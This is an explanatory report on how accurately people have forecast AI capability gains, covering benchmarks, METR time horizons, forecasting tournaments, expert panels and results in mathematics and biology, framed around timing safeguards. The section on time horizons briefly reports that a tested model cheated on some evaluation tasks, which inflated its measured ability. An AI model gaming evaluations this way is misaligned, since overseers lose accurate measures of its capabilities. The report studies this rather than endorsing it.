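# Planning for AI capability gains that arrive faster than forecast

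## What do forecasting and preparing for AI progress involve?

Planning for AI progress means deciding which safeguards to build, and when to start, before anyone knows what the next AI models will be able to do. Suppose a company needs nine months to build a safeguard against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and forecasters expect the dangerous capability in twelve months. The company starts at once, expecting to finish three months early. If the capability arrives in six months instead, the company will have a dangerous model and no safeguard for three months.

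The forecast in this case was off by half, but the error would have done no harm if the safeguard had taken five months to build. Anyone planning for AI therefore needs to know how far off forecasts tend to be and how long the protective work takes. There is now a record of forecast errors to consult, because forecasters have made many predictions about AI with specific dates and numbers since 2021.

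### Stating and scoring a forecast

Forecasters can be judged only on resolved forecasts, which are dated predictions whose outcomes are known. "AI will soon be good at hacking" never resolves because it has no date. When predicting a quantity, such as a test score or a date, forecasters usually give a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when its members' answers are put in order. The publication AI Digest asked 421 people to predict what AI would achieve in 2025. Their median forecast was that the best model would solve 40% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It solved 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

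A prediction interval shows how sure the forecaster is, which a median alone does not. A 90% interval, for example, is a range that should contain the outcome nine times in ten. For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster gives a probability. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a median probability of 60% that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, which it did.

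A common way to score such an answer is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If the event happened, an answer of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and an answer of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by doing that.

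Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event really has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 10% can expect an average score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while one who says 60% can expect 0.34. A single score of 0.81 is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Calibration is a better test because it compares stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happen over many forecasts.

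The Brier score penalizes underestimates and overestimates of a probability equally. A forecaster who put 10% on something that happened scores 0.81, as does one who put 90% on something that did not. For a planner, the first mistake leaves people unprotected, while the second leaves them with a safeguard they did not yet need, so the direction of the errors needs to be checked separately.

Bias and overconfidence are two forecasting faults that are easy to confuse. A forecaster is biased if their errors run mostly in one direction, and overconfident if their intervals are too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside them on both sides more often than they should. In the invented example below, Ann and Ben each predict the best model's percentage score on five tests.

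| Test | Outcome | Ann's median | Ann's 90% interval | Ben's median | Ben's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 25–55 | 58 | 54–62 |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 33–63 | 51 | 47–55 |
| 3 | 40 | 31 | 16–46 | 48 | 44–52 |
| 4 | 70 | 57 | 42–72 | 62 | 58–66 |
| 5 | 55 | 46 | 31–61 | 54 | 50–58 |

Every outcome came in above Ann's median, by nearly 11 points on average, but her intervals were wide enough to contain all five, so she recognized how uncertain she was. Ben's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel, leaving an average error of less than half a point. Yet four of the five outcomes fell outside his intervals, two above and two below, when he should have expected a miss about once in ten forecasts. Ann can correct her forecasts by adding about ten points, while Ben has to widen his ranges, because moving his medians wouldn't help. A planner who trusts Ann will repeatedly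 be late. One who trusts Ben will be late about as often as early, and will have nothing in reserve because Ben's narrow ranges made a reserve look unnecessary.

Real forecasters often have both faults, and a short record can mislead about either. If five questions were independent, an unbiased forecaster would see all five outcomes land above the median forecast only once in 32 tries. But AI questions are seldom independent, because one new training method can raise scores in coding, mathematics and computer use within the same year. Five misses are then closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

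### Measuring progress

Most numerical forecasts of AI concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A benchmark is saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it, and Epoch AI explains that models of widely different ability then get similar scores. Saturation also distorts the record of forecasts, because a prediction of 85% can be too low by at most 15 points, however strong the models are. Some people in the AI Digest survey overlooked that scores have a maximum and predicted results above 1.82 on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. Epoch AI estimated that 1.82 was about the highest score the tasks allow.

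The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, devised a measure with a higher ceiling. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays experienced professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then has each model try every task six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

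According to the newsletter Understanding AI, one of the harder tasks, which involves writing custom graphics-chip code for a financial trading tool, takes human programmers about eight hours. The newsletter reports that GPT-2, from 2019, could manage only tasks that take a person two seconds, while GPT-5, from 2025, could manage tasks of about three hours (METR's own figure is 2 hours 17 minutes). These times measure how long the tasks take people; models usually finish several times faster. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had inconsistent results on the rest.

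METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter. A model's chance of completing a task of length t is approximately 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is its 50% horizon. The fivefold gap implies that b is about 0.86, so a model completes about one in eight tasks that are ten times longer than its 50% horizon. At the seven-month pace, models reach one success in eight on tasks of a given length nearly two years before they reach one in two, and they need another 16 months to reach four in five. When a capability arrives therefore depends on the success rate a user needs. An employer may wait for four in five, while an attacker who can easily try again may be content with one in eight, though trying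 again helps only on tasks where the model's results vary between attempts.

However, by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The next month it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if those attempts were left out (METR, 2026). METR regarded none of these figures as robust. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

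METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. An accurate forecast of the time horizon can therefore still lead to a badly wrong forecast of what AI does in an office.

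The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids saturation in a different way, by merging many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI uses the results of models that have taken several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare models that took different ones. As older benchmarks saturate, newer ones measure further gains, and the scale has no maximum. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A ten-point step should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

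Epoch AI found that the best available models have gained about 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months, the same pace Newsroom America gives for METR's plot. At that pace, the gap between one success in eight and one in two shrinks from nearly two years to 14 months.

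Like any average, the index hides differences between a model's abilities, and Epoch AI concedes that describing a model by one number is "over-simplified". Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds data and recalculates, so a careful forecaster specifies which edition of the index will settle the question.

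### Warning time and preparation time

An upside surprise is a capability that arrives earlier or is stronger than planners forecast. "Upside" refers to speed, whether or not the result is welcome. The opposite is a stall, a period in which capabilities improve much more slowly than planned for. A stall costs money and may slightly damage credibility when safeguards are ready for models that have not arrived.

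Warning time is the time between the first sign that a capability is near and its arrival. Preparation time is the time needed to put the matching safeguards in place. A plan fails when preparation time exceeds warning time, which can happen even when the forecast is only modestly wrong. If a safeguard takes eleven months and a capability expected in twelve months arrives in ten, the company is exposed for a month. Delay lengthens the exposure. If the company in the opening example had put off its nine-month project until month three, as the forecast seemed to permit, it would have been exposed for six months instead of three.

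Such failures can happen even when a forecast is well calibrated. Epoch AI's trend line, based on models released up to June 2026, projected a best score on the index of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. The trend line would reach 174 about five months later. If the interval is sound, there was about a one in twenty chance that progress would be at least five months ahead of the central estimate, and a company that had allowed a three-month margin would not have been ready.

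Companies can give themselves warning time by acting on a test result below the dangerous level. Evaluators call this lower result an alert threshold, and its distance from the dangerous level a safety buffer. The warning time is the size of the buffer divided by the speed of progress. For example, if capabilities rise 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a seven-point buffer gives 14 months' warning, which is ample for a safeguard that takes nine months to prepare. At 14 points a year the same buffer gives six months, which is too short for that safeguard, and at 28 points a year it gives three. A further doubling in speed is not far-fetched. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible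 range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The company has usually defined the dangerous level in its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Frameworks call such a level a capability threshold, and a typical one is the ability to help a person with basic training make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and comply with it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six more companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework under commitments first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not yet published one. METR's *Published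 company policies* shows four new versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, so a company may revise the threshold it is preparing for before it finishes a safeguard that takes nine months to build.

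## Have forecasters underestimated AI progress?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Since 2021, several organised exercises have asked people to predict how AI models would score on particular benchmarks by particular dates. The forecasts have been too low more often than too high, and the largest errors have been underestimates. Some groups have been much more accurate than others.

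### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Entrants predicted the best score any model would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. Later exercises reused two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and most college graduates would solve fewer than half of them. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level.

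The best model solved 6.9% of MATH when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57.1%, but the best model scored about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. According to Planned Obsolescence, the blog of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the forecasters had thought even a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. The surprises were smaller on the other two benchmarks, where models improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognizing actions in videos and somewhat more slowly at classifying images subtly altered to fool them.

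The MATH result depended heavily on the deadline. A new model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If Steinhardt had set the deadline for 29 June, one day earlier, the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of nearly 38 points too low. The earlier deadline would have hidden the forecasters' underestimate only briefly, though, because the record stood at 69.6% a year later.

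Poor tools might also explain part of the error, because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that a wider limit might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, made without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the score models had already reached in 2022.

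Machine-learning researchers registered no predictions for that first year, so nobody can score their accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts AI experts among those who underestimated progress in the contest, but the evidence for 2022 is informal. Steinhardt was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did.

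In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results. The MATH score fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU score, 86.4%, at his 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their median for MMLU was only 72.5% that July, and the outcome again fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt acknowledges that two benchmarks are a small sample. Still, he and the Metaculus crowd had seen the same earlier surprise as the Hypermind forecasters and adjusted to it better.

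### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate record on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants forecast and debated in four stages and were rewarded both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They could not change their answers after 31 October.

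By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these were about AI performance, and participants had given low probabilities to all four outcomes. The figures below come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
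| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000, and the experts' figures at about one in 500. The outcomes were related, as is usual with AI questions, so the true chance was much higher. The gap between the groups is harder to explain this way, because the experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

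Some superforecasters seem to have started from outdated information. In the first stage, they gave a 5% chance that the top score on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggests they may have run out of time to account for this result. They raised their forecasts before the tournament ended, but not by enough.

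In the same tournament, superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions, though they had come closer on AI. They may have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect rapid change in their own subject, which helps only when the subject is changing fast.

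Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on these. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

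A planner still could not have predicted AI progress by assuming no change. On MATH, that assumption would have produced a forecast of about 50% for 2024, but models had already scored 20 points higher in mid-2023. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk, so their scores offer little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

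### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Forecasters did much better for 2025. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were predicting only about a year ahead, on five benchmarks related to AI research. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

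The group's median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench (1.1 against a result of 1.13) and on FrontierMath. It was too low on Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions (62% against the best model's 82%), and on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against 72.6%). But it was too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against the best model's 80.9%). If everyone habitually underestimates AI, a group this bullish might be about right on average, but we wouldn't expect it to overshoot on the benchmark that companies were advertising most.

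These errors look larger when set against the progress that forecasters expected. Cybench scores rose 47 points over the year, when the forecast implied 27. OSWorld scores rose 48 points instead of about 36, and SWE-bench Verified scores 26 points instead of 33. (The last figures start from 55%, the best score when the survey opened; OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 71.7%.)

More than a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. Based on the shares Epoch AI published, about 81% of those intervals contained the result across the five benchmarks, which is close to perfect calibration on average. The shares ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the share for that benchmark may now be lower.

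Part of this accuracy was luck. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people had answered the survey before the announcement and 275 answered after it. The first group's median for FrontierMath was about 30% below the final result, and the second group's was about 10% above it. The combined median of 40% was nearly perfect because the first group's underestimate offset the second group's overreaction to the news.

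The second group also had a misleading starting point. The score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, but the survey used Epoch AI's results to settle the question, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks two rival models might have scored higher, which would make the RE-Bench forecast an underestimate.

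Others overshot on FrontierMath by much more. Early in 2025, the 15 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, 25 points above the result, and gave a score below 52% only a one-in-four chance. A writer at Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had also expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% was reasonable. So people who knew the benchmark well and had just seen a large jump in scores could overestimate progress.

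The survey's 2026 edition closed on 25 January and covers the whole year, so its questions have not resolved yet. An early sign comes from Cotra, who placed third in the 2025 edition and in January forecast the 50% time horizon for the end of 2026. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

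The largest continuing exercise began in June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel five or six questions a month and plans to do so for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

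For most quantities, panelists forecast a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year for full participation and offers prizes for accuracy, scored by rules like the Brier score. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of participating experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Another difference was that 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Reweighting these groups to match their shares of the people invited made little difference to the results.

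In the first wave, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected the score to reach 90% by then. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that it had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date.

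Some of that rise may come from changes to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revised FrontierMath that corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the answer key has an error, so corrections can raise scores without any change in ability. But the experts presumably meant that models would not solve three-quarters of such problems until 2030, and models now solve nearly all the problems in the corrected version.

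In the fourth wave of the survey, in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Under the question's rules, that score meant the 2026 result could be no lower than 33%.

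The test set, however, had only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%, so the experts' 14% was too low, but one model's score on so few problems is not enough to tell by how much. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems in a set of that size, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

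In the survey's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. More than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

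A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December is a doubling roughly every seven months, the average pace since 2019. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours. The panel expected much slower progress after that. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours in 2030, which is only one and a quarter doublings from 3.4 hours. Together, the two forecasts imply one doubling every two and a half to three years. The median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037.

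The panel has cautiously begun to revise its views. In the first and eighth waves, respondents rated how important AI will be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

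Nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups in nine months. Nobody can yet say whether either group moved far enough, because the question is about 2040.

### How each group has done

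Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared these groups' forecasts in October 2026. He checked the panel's median answers, his own answers and company leaders' predictions against the results available by then. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

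Todd also reviewed his own forecasts. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, which were higher than most of the panel's forecasts but still far too low. His forecast of about six hours for the 80% time horizon looked on track, and AI use at work and company revenue were within his forecast intervals. Of the forecasts he had published in March 2025, before joining the panel, he judged about three on track and three or four too slow.

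His comparison is limited because he alone chose which forecasts to include, and he gives no overall score for ranking the groups. Several of the questions, such as the time horizon at the end of 2026, had not resolved when he wrote. Most of his evidence on experts, superforecasters and the public also comes from the panel, so it does not independently confirm the panel's results.

The evidence of underestimation is clearest for the general public. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts by experts and the public and found that the public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of them and more on 21%. Since the experts' benchmark forecasts have been too low, the public's have usually been worse.

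Despite their reputation for accuracy, superforecasters trailed the experts badly in the 2022 tournament. Todd's view that they are still among the worst fits that result better than it fits the panel. There, the institute found that the two groups mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall. The superforecasters seem to have learned from their 2022 error, since by spring 2026 their median time horizon was slightly longer than the experts' and they expected the eight-hour mark two years sooner.

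AI experts have forecast better than either group, but still not well. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and mid-2022. In 2016 the researchers were reasonably well calibrated, with errors in both directions. In 2022 they expected it to be years before models could do tasks such as writing a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could do within months, according to Planned Obsolescence.

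The most accurate forecasts came from people who follow AI closely and choose to make forecasts about it: Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd in 2022, and the AI Digest respondents in 2025. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, which is easier than forecasting two or three years ahead, as the tournament's participants did, or to 2030, as the panel did for FrontierMath. But the panel also underestimated progress over shorter periods. Its 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was too low within weeks, and the growth it expected in the time horizon over eight months had largely arrived in three weeks. People who follow AI closely also made errors in the other direction, overestimating progress on FrontierMath in early 2025.

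The table lists the main numerical forecasts from each exercise, with medians unless it says otherwise.

| Exercise and forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021: Hypermind forecasters | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too low |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022: superforecasters / experts | Probability of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% / 8.6% | It happened | Too low |
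| | Cost of renewable hydrogen per kg, 2024 | $4.50 / $3.50 | $7.50 | Too optimistic |
| AI Digest survey for 2025: 421 respondents | Cybench | 62% | 82% | Far too low |
| | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Metaculus, early 2025: 15 forecasters | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% | Far too high |
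| Longitudinal panel, 2025: experts / public | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% / 50% | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
| Longitudinal panel, 2025: experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Longitudinal panel, 2026: experts / superforecasters | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 / 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May | Probably too low |
| Todd's own forecast, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |

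## On which kinds of task were forecasts too low, and where too high?

Forecasters underestimated AI most in mathematics. They overestimated how much it would help beginners in a biology laboratory, and earlier forecasters overestimated progress in robots and driverless cars. AI became able to do everyday and creative tasks about when forecasters expected, or a little earlier. AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecast, but the effect on the wider economy has been as small as most people expected.

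### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven open math problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

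Todd dates the first solution to September 2026. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) identifies the problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, working with the company's Claude models. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge also published 17 million lines of formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The researchers had expected to wait nearly 30 years, but it took less than two.

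AI also solved many less famous problems. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they value very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were solved in any year.

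Counterexamples, which a long search can turn up without much insight, made up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 results cover roughly one in eleven, so the model still failed on most of them. A forecast that one particular problem would stay unsolved would usually have been right. But the researchers were asked about a solution to any problem of a certain fame, and a model that solves one in eleven will soon solve one that qualifies if trying them all takes little effort.

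In earlier surveys, researchers' expectations for mathematics changed considerably from one survey to the next. AI Impacts asked them when AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. The median answer was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. In the 2023 survey, the median was 22 years, or about 2045, according to VentureBeat, which is eight years later than in the 2022 survey. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences instead of two, which may explain some of the change.

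In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that respondents to the same 2023 survey saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047. Yet the median forecast for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was 27 years, or about 2050. These forecasts are inconsistent, because "every possible task" includes solving such problems. The respondents had probably not considered how the two questions were related, which is a reason to be cautious about any single date from these surveys.

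The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did better in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Aigazine puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%. The experts disagreed widely about 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Even Todd gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

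### Biology

In biology, forecasts of AI performance were too low for a written test and too high for laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test on diagnosing and fixing problems in virology experiments.

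*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median survey respondent thought AI would not match a team of top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The error mattered because the experts thought this capability would make a human-caused epidemic more likely. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team on the test. AI met that condition at least five years earlier than they had forecast.

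That estimate assumed that a model with expert knowledge would make its users much more capable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, including o3. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

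Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results in advance. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. On AI benchmarks in 2022, experts had been more accurate than superforecasters.

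The forecasters also overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI, so some of this error was unrelated to AI. Their two medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated 1.3 times for the core sequence, with a 95% range of about 0.7 to 2.35. The forecasters' ratio is near the top of that range, so it looks too high, but the trial doesn't rule it out. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

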